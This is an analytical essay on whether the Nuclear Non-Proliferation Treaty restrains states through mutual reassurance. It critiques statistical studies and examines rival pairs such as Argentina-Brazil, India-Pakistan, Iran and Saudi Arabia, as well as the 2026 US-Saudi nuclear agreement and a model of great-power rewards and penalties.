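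Peh and Park are more optimistic about the effects of discovering a violation. In their account of North Korea, catching a violator also shows other members that inspections work. Both effects are plausible, because a government that reads about a secret programme learns both that another state cheated and that it was caught. The government's reaction depends on which of these surprised it more. Kaplow's trend counts programmes rather than discoveries, so it cannot separate the two effects. Peh and Park study one country in detail, so their evidence cannot show how members in general respond.

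The results on inspections are also uncertain because the share of members under inspection and its three-year trend are the same for every state in a given year. The data cover around 5,000 country-years but provide only 43 yearly observations of these two measures. Anything else that changed for many countries at the same time could explain the pattern.

Kaplow calls the 1990s the only decade of the nuclear age in which no new country started a weapons programme. South Africa dismantled its arsenal and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited, and 51 countries became NPT members. Kaplow suggests that these successes encouraged further restraint. But the Cold War had just ended, which changed the threats many governments faced and the help they could expect from the superpowers.

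The sizes of the estimates also suggest that inspections are a proxy for other changes. Taken literally, the table implies that raising the share of members under full inspections by ten percentage points would cut the odds of a programme by at least 97%. Inspections in a few more countries are very unlikely to have so large an effect by themselves.

### Does a state's own programme count?

The three-year trend is also flawed because its definition does not exclude the state whose behaviour the model is meant to explain. Suppose a new leader starts a weapons programme for prestige, and nothing changes elsewhere. The number of violators rises by one that year, so the data show a state building a bomb while the treaty's record worsens, even though the state was not reacting to anyone. When the state gives up the programme, its own return to compliance improves the record.

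The trend was never worse than 4, so a single state's own programme can account for much of it. Some of the apparent doubling of the odds may therefore come from how Kaplow counts violations.

The same problem weakens one of Kaplow's checks, which compares members with states outside the treaty. Members are about 10 percentage points less likely than outsiders to seek nuclear weapons when the record is improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it is worsening. Kaplow reasons that a government frightened by a neighbour's bomb would respond whether or not it had signed the treaty, so the difference must come from members' loss of confidence in the treaty. But only a member's programme adds to the count of NPT violations, so members would seem more responsive than outsiders even if no state responded to any other.

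Kaplow avoids this problem in another check by counting only violations outside each state's own region, which also excludes the state's own programme. The effect remains positive and statistically significant, but Kaplow does not report its size. This is some evidence that states are more likely to seek the bomb when violations elsewhere are increasing, but the doubling in the table is not a reliable measure of how much more likely.

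This check also excludes nearby rivals, because Kaplow wanted to distinguish a loss of faith in the treaty from fear of a particular neighbour. The most robust result is therefore about distant violations. It supports the idea that members watch compliance with the treaty as a whole, whereas Sagan's version of the argument is about neighbours. Kaplow's only direct evidence about neighbours is the uncertain estimate for rivals.

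Distant states may also start programmes in the same years without watching each other. In the 1970s, for example, suppliers offered reactors and fuel technology to many countries at once. A government that had wanted a bomb for years might have acted once it could buy the equipment.

Secrecy makes a shared cause harder to dismiss. Historians have since learned of programmes that most governments did not know about at the time, and a state cannot lose confidence because of a violation it has never heard of. Kaplow argues that this should make the measured effect smaller than the true one, since some of the violations in the data could not have influenced anyone. That is right if the known violations caused the reactions. But if hidden programmes also rise and fall together, a shared cause becomes more likely.

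Kaplow therefore repeats the analysis assuming that governments knew less. In one version, only states with a nuclear-armed ally know about programmes in their first five years. In another, only states with above-average incomes do, and in a third, states know about new programmes in their own region but not elsewhere. The result holds in all three versions. Governments may have had better or worse information than any of these versions assume, but the finding does not depend on every government knowing about every new programme.

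The later versions keep the main conclusion. Kaplow again covers 1968 to 2010 in a 2022 article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* and reports that members are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there have been more violations recently. *Compliance*, a chapter in Kaplow's 2022 book *Signing Away the Bomb*, combines the statistical tests with an account of how Japan weighed its nuclear options. The coefficients given here come from the 2013 version.

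### Does joining the treaty make a difference?

If the NPT restrains states at all, members should be less likely to seek nuclear weapons than similar states outside it. CSIS reproduces a survey of 13 statistical studies that tested this. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings can be hard to sum up. Jo and Gartzke, for example, found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty did not seem to reduce proliferation worldwide.

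Simply comparing treaty members with non-members is misleading because governments choose whether to join. Governments that never wanted nuclear weapons give up nothing by signing and still receive the benefits, while those that want them have more reason to stay out.

Suppose the treaty has no effect. Of 100 states, 80 have little interest in the bomb and a 0.5% chance of pursuing it in any year. The other 20 states are interested and have an 8% chance. If 78 of the uninterested states and 5 of the interested states join, the average annual chance is about 1% among members and 7% among outsiders. Anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

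Some states do not fit either group. A government that wants the bomb may join the treaty because its allies insist, then find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. Another may join sincerely but later acquire a leader who regrets joining and cannot expel the inspectors without alarming other states. The treaty restrains both. Outsiders will find them hard to distinguish from a state that never wanted the bomb, and all three have good reason to deny ever wanting it.

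States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have wanted nuclear weapons less to begin with, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this by estimating how likely each state was to ratify the treaty. They then matched country-years that were similar in this likelihood and in other respects, but in which one state had joined and the other had not. If both states seemed equally inclined to join, a difference in their later behaviour is less likely to come from what they wanted at the start.

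According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for states outside the NPT and 1.14% for members. These figures happen to be close to those in the example with a useless treaty, but Fuhrmann and Lupu had matched members with similar non-members, so selection can explain their result only to the extent that the matching failed.

The matching may have partly failed, because researchers can match states only on what they can observe. Two countries may have similar incomes, enemies and records of signing treaties, but the president of one may have privately decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden influence like this would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS regards their study as the most credible statistical evidence that the NPT limits proliferation, but doubts that statistics can ever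 settle the question. To be certain, we would have to compare our world with one that had no NPT, or assign states to the treaty at random.

Near-universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made it even harder to compare members with non-members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and already have the bomb, so their behavior is weak evidence of what Brazil or Egypt would do if the treaty disappeared.

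The finding also leaves a gap in the argument from neighbours, because Fuhrmann and Lupu ask whether a state's membership restrains that state. Membership could restrain a state that never considered its neighbour, because inspectors would catch it building or because leaving would be embarrassing. If the argument from neighbours is right, then when one rival joins and accepts inspections, the other should become less likely to build. A suitable test would follow pairs of rivals and compare each state's behaviour before and after the other joined. It would also have to allow for pairs that joined together because their relations had already improved.

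### Too few programmes, and too little known about them

These studies cover thousands of country-years but have less evidence than they appear to, because most of the data are years in which countries such as Norway continued to abstain from seeking nuclear weapons. Kaplow counts 16 states, apart from the five nuclear-weapon states, that have had active weapons programmes since 1968. Only nine of them belonged to the NPT at some point while their programmes were running. North Korea is the only member that went on to acquire a weapon, and it announced its withdrawal first.

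There are so few programmes that a decision about a single country can change the results. Kaplow started with Jo and Gartzke's list and added Libya from 1970 to 2003 and Syria from 2001 to 2007. Singh and Way's list has dates that differ from both. These disagreements are hard to avoid because countries rarely announce that they are starting a weapons programme. Its first years may consist of training physicists and buying a research reactor, which a country would also do if it wanted only electricity or medical isotopes.

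Start dates matter especially in studies of reactive proliferation. If one state started a nuclear weapons program in 1974 and its rival started one in 1976, the rival may have been responding to the first state. If new documents show that the rival started in 1973, the order is reversed, and what looked like a reaction may have been a cause. Uncertainty of two or three years can therefore ruin a study of who followed whom, though it would hardly affect a study of whether rich countries are more likely to build bombs.

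Researchers can also test these models on cases that were not used to build them. They estimate a model from most of the data, then check whether it identifies the nuclear programmes in the rest. This is a demanding test because programmes are rare, so a model that always predicts "no programme" would be right nearly every time without explaining anything. Mark Bell used this method and others in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), and found that the factors scholars had proposed only weakly explained which states sought the bomb.

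One reason may be that the causes of proliferation have changed since 1945. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built models from one period at a time and tested their predictions on other periods. The results suggest that the causes shifted as technology became easier to obtain, the balance of power changed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was created. An average over the whole nuclear age could then hide a strong reaction to rivals in one period and a weak one in another.

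### Reactions that never have to happen

Even perfect records might not show how often states would match a rival's bomb, because a state that expects its rival to respond may never start. Imagine 20 pairs of rivals. In each pair, one state would like to be the only one with a bomb, and it knows how its neighbour would react. In 10 pairs the neighbour would build a bomb too, and in the other 10 it would do nothing. The states that expect a response all hold back, while half of the others go ahead.

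Half of the neighbours would have reacted to a rival's weapons programme, and the expectation that they would kept 10 of the pairs unarmed. A researcher would find only five programmes and no reactions, and might wrongly conclude that a rival's programme makes no difference. The programmes we can observe are disproportionately those of states that thought their neighbours would not react.

Successful reassurance hides whether states would react to a rival's nuclear programme. If inspections convince each of two rivals that the other is abstaining, neither starts a programme, so neither has anything to react to. We should therefore expect a low rate of reactive proliferation if states do build when their rivals build and the treaty works, but also if most states do not care what their neighbours build.

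To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what each government believed about its rival and was preparing to do. CSIS recommends detailed historical studies for this reason, although the dates available for them are also uncertain. Cabinet minutes and intelligence files can reveal a plan to respond that was never carried out, which a list of weapons programmes would omit.

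## What happened between actual pairs of rivals?

The history of two rivals can sometimes show whether one government held back because the other did, which statistics cannot. The argument from neighbours explains a case only if each government's choice depended on the other's, each could see enough of the other's programme to judge it, and each could have responded in time. Rivals can reassure each other without the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the argument also requires the treaty to have provided some of the information or confidence they relied on.

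### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, military governments in Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America. Both refused to join the NPT, which they thought discriminatory. Argentina opened its first nuclear power station in 1974. A year later, Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA was to inspect that programme. But Brazil's armed forces soon began a secret one, in which the navy developed centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

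In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium too. Either announcement could have started an arms race, but each government told the other's president before it told the public.

Relations had begun to improve under the generals. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1980 they agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. The civilian presidents who followed, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, made a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985 and then opened their most sensitive plants to each other. Sarney toured Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar in 1988. Although a president on a tour cannot check whether uranium is missing, the visits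 were a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes, because a government that planned to make bomb material at a plant would have had more to lose by showing it to a rival.

In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft more than 300 metres deep that the military had apparently drilled for nuclear tests at an air force site in the Amazon. That November, Collor and President Carlos Menem of Argentina declared that their countries would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. In July 1991 the two governments banned all nuclear explosives, including those meant for digging canals, and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

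ABACC borrows specialists from the two countries' nuclear authorities. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so each country's experts see what its neighbour is doing. If either side obstructed the other's inspectors, it would have to expect the same treatment. The IAEA joined under a four-party agreement that was signed in December 1991 and took effect in 1994. The IAEA draws its own conclusions, which protects other countries in case the two neighbours cover for each other.

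Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both governments had already declared restraint and accepted inspections, so membership cannot explain that restraint. The treaty may have helped indirectly, since ABACC could use accounting methods that the IAEA had developed largely for NPT members. Suppliers also increasingly refused to sell nuclear technology to countries that kept some plants closed to inspectors, which gave both governments a commercial reason to open theirs.

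Argentina and Brazil may not have needed much reassurance about each other. In 2012 the historians Rodrigo Mallea and Matias Spektor and the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler brought together former officials and scientists from both countries, and published the discussions in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). The participants' accounts suggest that both governments were driven more by a desire for technological independence than by fear of the other's bomb, and that they shared a dislike of pressure from the United States and other suppliers. Retired officials may remember an old rivalry as friendlier than it was, especially if it ended well. But the two governments did give each other advance notice of their enrichment programmes, which they would hardly have done if they had expected a nuclear attack from each other.

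If those memories are right, Argentina and Brazil did not fear each other enough to need inspectors to prevent an arms race. The loss from being the only unarmed state, *l* in the payoff table, may never have seemed large enough to justify building a bomb. ABACC still removed doubts that could have grown under a less friendly government. It is good evidence that rivals can set up intrusive inspections without the NPT, but weak evidence that such inspections would work between states that are very afraid of each other.

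### India and Pakistan

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, two years after it defeated India in a border war. Neorealists treat India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, as a response to China, but Sagan doubts that it was simply that.

India's leaders argued about whether to build nuclear weapons. If they had thought India's survival depended on matching China, they would have started a crash programme. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy programme, said publicly that bombs would be cheap. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri resisted building them, sought some form of nuclear protection from other countries, and allowed only preliminary work on a "peaceful" explosion. Both men died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped even that work, though scientists later resumed it.

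Indira Gandhi eventually approved the test with a few advisers and scientists. According to Sagan, the armed forces had no part in planning how India might use such a weapon, and the defence and foreign ministers learned of the test only days beforehand. Gandhi's government was facing a national railway strike at the time, and her popularity rose sharply after the explosion. India then waited many years to build a usable arsenal, although it would have needed one to deter China.

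These facts suggest that India was not simply responding to China, but the Chinese test still mattered. Without it, Bhabha would have had a much weaker case for a bomb, and Shastri would have had less reason to look for protection. The test made an Indian bomb a serious possibility, while domestic politics seems to have determined when India tested one and what it did next.

Pakistan's choice depended more clearly on its neighbour, but the timing makes it harder to explain as a response to India's bomb. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's scientists in January 1972 and told them to work towards a nuclear weapon, more than two years before India's nuclear explosion. A month earlier, Pakistan had lost a war to India, and its eastern half had become Bangladesh. Sagan lists Pakistan as a state that may have sought the bomb to counter a conventional threat. India's explosion later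 made the programme more urgent, and A. Q. Khan brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Bhutto might have wanted a bomb even if he had been certain that India would never build one, because India would still have had the larger army.

Pakistan nevertheless made offers that match Sagan's "if, and only if" almost word for word, and India refused each one. Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia in 1974. In 1979 it offered to join the NPT and accept full IAEA inspections if India did the same, and suggested that the two countries inspect each other's plants.

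Pakistan gave up very little by making the offers. When it made the 1979 offers, it was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta and had good reason to expect India to refuse. Pakistan could appear reasonable abroad while India took the blame for the deadlock. But India might have accepted even an insincere offer, and a mutual ban would have suited Pakistan well, since India had more money, more scientists and a head start. We cannot tell from the offers whether Pakistan would have kept to such a ban.

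India had a reason to refuse Pakistan's proposals even if they were sincere, because they would have bound India but not China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed China to keep its weapons, whereas India, which had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, could join only by promising never to have any. The treaty can assure a state that its unarmed rivals will stay unarmed, but it offered India no comparable assurance about China, the rival India cited.

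India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, soon after a party that favoured an open nuclear arsenal came to power. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India faced a nuclear-armed neighbour, clearly meaning China, which had helped Pakistan become nuclear-armed too. Clinton offered Pakistan aid and repeatedly asked its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to test in return, but Pakistan did so on 28 and 30 May.

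Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seventeen days after India did, which is too little time to build a bomb from nothing. Both countries had been able to assemble weapons for about a decade, so Pakistan's tests show that it would match a public display, which is different from deciding to build weapons. Each government had known roughly what the other could do, but neither had inspectors in the other's weapons plants. American satellites were also unreliable. They detected India's preparations for a test in 1995, and the United States persuaded it not to go ahead, but the satellites missed the preparations in 1998.

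India and Pakistan have managed one modest form of openness. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement covers. Neither side inspects the sites on the other's list.

### Egypt beside an undeclared arsenal

Egypt fits poorly with the claim that states forgo nuclear weapons only while their neighbours do. When the United States revealed in December 1960 that Israel was building a reactor at Dimona, President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would get nuclear weapons if Israel did. Israel had probably assembled its first crude bombs by the time of the war of June 1967. Egypt signed the NPT a year later, ratified it in 1981, and still has no nuclear weapons.

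Nasser's threat was plainly conditional, and Egypt was interested in nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Energy and Proliferation in the Middle East* (Einhorn, 2018) lists Egypt among the states in the region that pursued a nuclear weapon capability, along with Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. None of the five has succeeded. Egypt's threat to match a rival counted for little because Egypt could not carry it out. It had only a small research reactor from the Soviet Union and no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and after its defeat in 1967 it had more urgent uses for its money.

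Egypt's information about Dimona was also misleading. American experts visited the site several times in the 1960s but never found the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. The United States passed some of their reassuring findings on to Nasser. The inspections therefore helped keep the region calm for a while, but they did so by misleading Egypt. The visits were short, Israel controlled what the visitors saw, and the United States had its own reasons to want Egypt to worry less.

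Egypt's leaders did not act as if they were helpless once they believed that Israel had the bomb. Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the occupied Sinai in 1973, made peace in 1979, and then received large amounts of American aid. By the time it ratified the NPT, it had the prospect of regaining Sinai and wanted to buy foreign reactors, which membership made easier. Egypt has therefore continued to abstain even though the condition Nasser set for abstaining no longer holds. Either its leaders must have judged the loss from being the only unarmed rival, *l*, to be smaller than the cost of a bomb, *c*, or they had no affordable way to build one.

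Egypt insists on reciprocity only for a smaller commitment, refusing to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It still campaigns for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

### Iran, and what inspectors can see there

Iran has been the region's main nuclear worry since 2002. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, it limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol. In 2016, Brookings' *The Iran deal and regional nuclear proliferation risks, explained* reported Robert Einhorn and Richard Nephew's view that no likely candidate in the Middle East seemed both inclined and able to build its own bomb. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment and, in 2021, stopped applying the protocol.

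Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. In the following months, inspectors returned to some undamaged plants but not the bombed ones, and could not check where the enriched uranium was.

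A second and longer war followed in 2026. In March, Ynet's *The Riyadh bypass* (2026) described sustained American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear and military infrastructure. Iran attacked nearly every country in the region that year, according to the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation*. CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reported that by June President Trump was promoting a framework agreement with Tehran to end the fighting. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment criticised a new deal with Iran for hiding disagreements behind vague wording.

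Iran has fewer working plants since the wars, and other countries know less about what remains. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that supports stronger inspections, still expected that Iran's nuclear material would be hard to account for with certainty after the strikes. Sealed containers and regular measurements are of little use if inspectors cannot reach the containers or the material is under rubble. Until inspectors find and measure the stock, they cannot rule out that Iran has moved some of it to a secret site.

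The two-by-two payoff table leaves out the option of bombing a rival's nuclear plants. Israel already had nuclear weapons, so it did not need to match an Iranian bomb, and it chose to destroy Iran's plants before Iran had one. For a third state such as Saudi Arabia, an attack may help by delaying an Iranian bomb for years, but if Iran reacts by hiding what it has left, the attack also lowers *d*, the chance of finding a secret programme early enough to respond.

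### Saudi Arabia's promise to follow

Saudi leaders have stated the conditional choice more openly than almost anyone since the UN inquiry of 1962. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that his country did not want a bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The foreign minister repeated the point that year, and in 2022 his successor said that if Iran got a working weapon, "all bets are off". In September 2023 the crown prince told Fox News that if Iran got a bomb, "we have to get one".

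These statements fit an assurance game, but a government might also make them to deter Iran from building a bomb, or to get protection and technology from the United States. A private assessment would be better evidence than a television interview. *US nuclear pact puts Saudi Arabia on path to the bomb* (Honrada, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that American intelligence thinks Saudi Arabia has not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. That is consistent with both the public threat and a wish for a bomb that has little to do with Iran.

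For now, Saudi Arabia could not build a bomb quickly. It has no power reactor, its one research reactor has no fuel, and it has no plant that can make bomb material, although it owns Chinese ballistic missiles that could carry a warhead. Its quickest response would be to turn to another country's nuclear arsenal. In September 2025 it signed a defence pact with Pakistan under which each treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself, but the published terms do not mention nuclear weapons.

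Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, which forbids it from acquiring nuclear weapons, as its leaders have threatened to do if a rival gets them. They seem to regard membership as a promise they can withdraw under Article X if a rival's bomb endangers the country's supreme interests.

### Latent capability is not a weapon

Saudi Arabia could shorten the delay by acquiring latent capability, such as an enrichment plant. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington notes that all NPT members may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards. Such a plant is therefore legal and is not a weapons programme. But the same machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade comes in the early stages.

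A plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade does most of the work before the uranium leaves the civilian range. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. If a plant could remove only the unwanted atoms, it would have to discard 860 to reach 5% uranium-235, which is enough for an ordinary reactor. It would then have to discard another 105 to reach 20%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the process, but they too do most of the work early.

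To build a bomb it can deliver, a state with enriched uranium must still turn the uranium into metal parts, make explosives that force them together in the right way, and fit the device to a missile or an aircraft. Each step takes time and may reveal the programme. In 2025 Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond what a power reactor needs, but no known weapon.

Neighbours react to latent capability in very different ways. Argentina and Brazil both kept their enrichment plants, and each became more comfortable with the other's once its own inspectors could go inside. Iran's plants prompted two rounds of bombing. The machines were similar, but the cases differed in how much others could see, how far enrichment had gone, and how bad relations already were.

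### What the US-Saudi agreement permits

The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. American law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before companies can export reactors and fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised the highest non-proliferation standards without mentioning enrichment, but Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material!"

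As the Arms Control Association quotes the agreement, uranium it covers "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", after a two-year joint study that begins when the agreement takes effect. If the two governments then approved a plant in Saudi Arabia using American technology, it could enrich uranium to 5%. They could raise the limit to 20% only after a second study of that higher level.

Trump's statement therefore misdescribes the text, but the text does not give Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant either. According to an official memorandum described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement is a legal pathway that does not oblige the United States to transfer enrichment technology. Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, since it does not yet have a reactor. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi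 Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) thinks the study may only postpone the argument. He finds it hard to imagine that the study would currently justify a Saudi plant on commercial grounds, since buying fuel is cheaper for most countries.

Two confidential letters may contain more. Press reports have described a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never learned how the centrifuges worked. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from a think tank that opposes the deal, finds no such terms in the agreement itself. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years if the study concluded against an American-built plant. If this is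 right, an unfavourable study would delay Saudi enrichment but not prevent it.

The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would instead apply a special safeguards agreement to "covered sites", where the two countries carry out their joint work. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | Comprehensive safeguards, which Saudi Arabia has | US-Saudi safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has not accepted |
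|---|---|---|---|
| Where it mainly applies | Declared nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Sites of US-Saudi nuclear cooperation | The whole nuclear industry, including research and centrifuge workshops |
| Short-notice visits | Limited | 24 hours' notice, or 2 if inspectors are already on site | Usually a day's notice, or less on site |
| Mining by Saudi Arabia alone | Not covered | Apparently not covered | Covered |
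| A suspicious undeclared place | The IAEA can demand a special inspection | The three parties consult | Inspectors can ask for access |

Commentators differ most over the last row. FDD concludes that the new arrangement would not let inspectors into undeclared sites, Arms Control Association analysts think it probably would not, and Menton calls the matter unclear. The wording supports the critics, because if a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the two governments promise only to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it. The agency would keep its existing right to demand a special inspection, but North Korea refused such a demand in 1993.

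For a neighbour such as Iran, undeclared sites matter most. Inspectors at an American-built plant would probably notice missing uranium, but Iraq's programme of the 1980s was almost entirely at sites that inspectors did not visit. Saudi Arabia has denied reports that it built a uranium-processing plant with China and declined to comment on reports of another undeclared site. The new arrangement may not be enough to establish whether such sites exist.

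Supporters of the deal reply that the strictest terms are rare. Menton counts 26 such American agreements, and only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan require the partner to give up both enrichment and reprocessing. But only two American partners, Argentina and Brazil, lack the Additional Protocol, and they have ABACC. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also accepts a regional inspection system in place of the Protocol when its members consider selling enrichment plants. Saudi Arabia has no counterpart to ABACC, since it and Iran will not inspect each other's plants.

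Restraint in the Gulf is conditional for enrichment too. The Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, but their agreement lets them reopen the terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones. This is close to Sagan's bargain, applied to fuel plants instead of bombs. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia had not accepted them either. A Saudi enrichment plant might discourage an Iranian bomb by making the kingdom's threat to match Iran more believable, but it would also give Iran a new reason to want one.

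The agreement had not taken effect by early December 2026. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, which started a review period of 90 days of continuous session. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block it (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December they expected a vote within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026), but the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, and Trump could veto it if it did.

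AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the deal would come into force later in December, though the Democrats, who had just won both chambers of Congress, could still delay its implementation. The IAEA's board must also approve the special safeguards before any joint work starts. Trump has added the condition that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the deal's text does not require this.

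### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have stayed in the NPT without building a bomb, although North Korea left the treaty and tested its first device in 2006. Both could build one much faster than Saudi Arabia could. Japan reprocesses spent fuel with American consent and has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over 1,000 significant quantities. It has accepted the Additional Protocol, so inspectors watch that stock closely.

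Neither Japan nor South Korea has always been committed to going without nuclear weapons. In December 1964, two months after China's first test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others did. Three years later he announced that Japan would not possess them, make them or allow them on its territory. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew 20,000 troops. North Korea had no bomb at the time, and doubt about its American ally seems to have been South Korea's motive. It gave up the programme under American pressure. Both countries still rely on the American security guarantee.

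The two Koreas made almost the same promises that Argentina and Brazil had just made. In a joint declaration that took effect in February 1992, they renounced nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing and agreed to inspect each other. But they were still preparing for war with each other, and they never agreed on which sites inspectors could visit. The South wanted to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and the North refused.

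Both countries still officially oppose acquiring nuclear weapons, though South Korea has made some movement towards latent capability. In November 2025 the United States dropped its long opposition to South Korean uranium enrichment, and by September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of that enrichment, without any transfer of American technology, according to the Arms Control Association. President Lee Jae Myung's government has ruled out nuclear weapons. In Japan, an official in the prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that the country should have them. The government's chief spokesman replied the next day that Japan was keeping to Sato's three principles.

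## Did reassurance cause restraint, or did something else?

South Korea had little reason to trust North Korea's promises, yet it did not build nuclear weapons. It had an American security guarantee and was under American pressure. Many other states that abstained also had reasons unrelated to their neighbours' restraint. Herzog sorts explanations of why states join treaties like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. The argument that states abstain because they expect their neighbours to do the same is one version of the national-security explanation. If other causes account for most restraint, the treaty could fail even with its inspectors in place, and losing them might not lead many states to build bombs.

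### Payment and punishment

In Verdier's model, great powers offer states something in return for restraint. Local rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the gain from being the only armed state, *g*, equals the loss from being the only unarmed one, *l*. Verdier calls this shared value *z*, the intensity of the rivalry. Whatever its rival does, building nuclear weapons improves a state's payoff by *z* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of building them.

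The great powers, which Verdier treats as a single buyer, can make restraint more attractive in three ways. They pay a reward *r* to a state that joins the treaty and complies, impose a penalty *e* on one that stays out, and impose a penalty *s* on a member they catch building. A cheat escapes with probability *q*, and loses the reward if caught. If the rival abstains, a state's payoffs are:

- if it joins and complies: *r*
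- if it stays out and builds: *z* − *c* − *e*
- if it joins and cheats: *z* − *c* + *qr* − (1 − *q*)*s*

The smallest reward that makes complying as good as staying out is *r* = *z* − *c* − *e*. With that reward, the smallest penalty that makes complying as good as cheating is *s* = *e* + (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*).

Suppose *z* is 10, *c* is 3, *e* is 2 and half of all cheats escape. The reward must be 5 and the penalty for cheating 9. If four in five cheats escape, the penalty must rise to 30. Inspections matter in this model because they let the great powers deter cheating with smaller threats, even if the neighbour never sees the results.

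The great powers must also decide whether to offer every state the same terms. Suppose ten states need rewards of $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $100 million, and each negotiation costs $50 million. A single treaty must pay every state what the most reluctant one needs, so it costs $1,050 million. Ten separate deals pay each state only what it needs, but with ten negotiations they also cost $1,050 million. Combining the two approaches is cheaper. A treaty that pays $50 million attracts the five easiest states for $300 million, and tailored deals with the other five cost $650 million, for a total of $950 million. If each state's restraint is worth $135 million to the great powers, they will leave out the two most reluctant states, which would cost $140 million and $150 million.

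Verdier finds all three groups in the treaty's history. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly in return for little more than access to fuel for research reactors. South Korea needed a tailored deal. When it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in South Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, but the great powers did not punish them as consistently as the model requires. President Carter exempted India from sanctions, and the United States gave Pakistan military aid during the 1980s.

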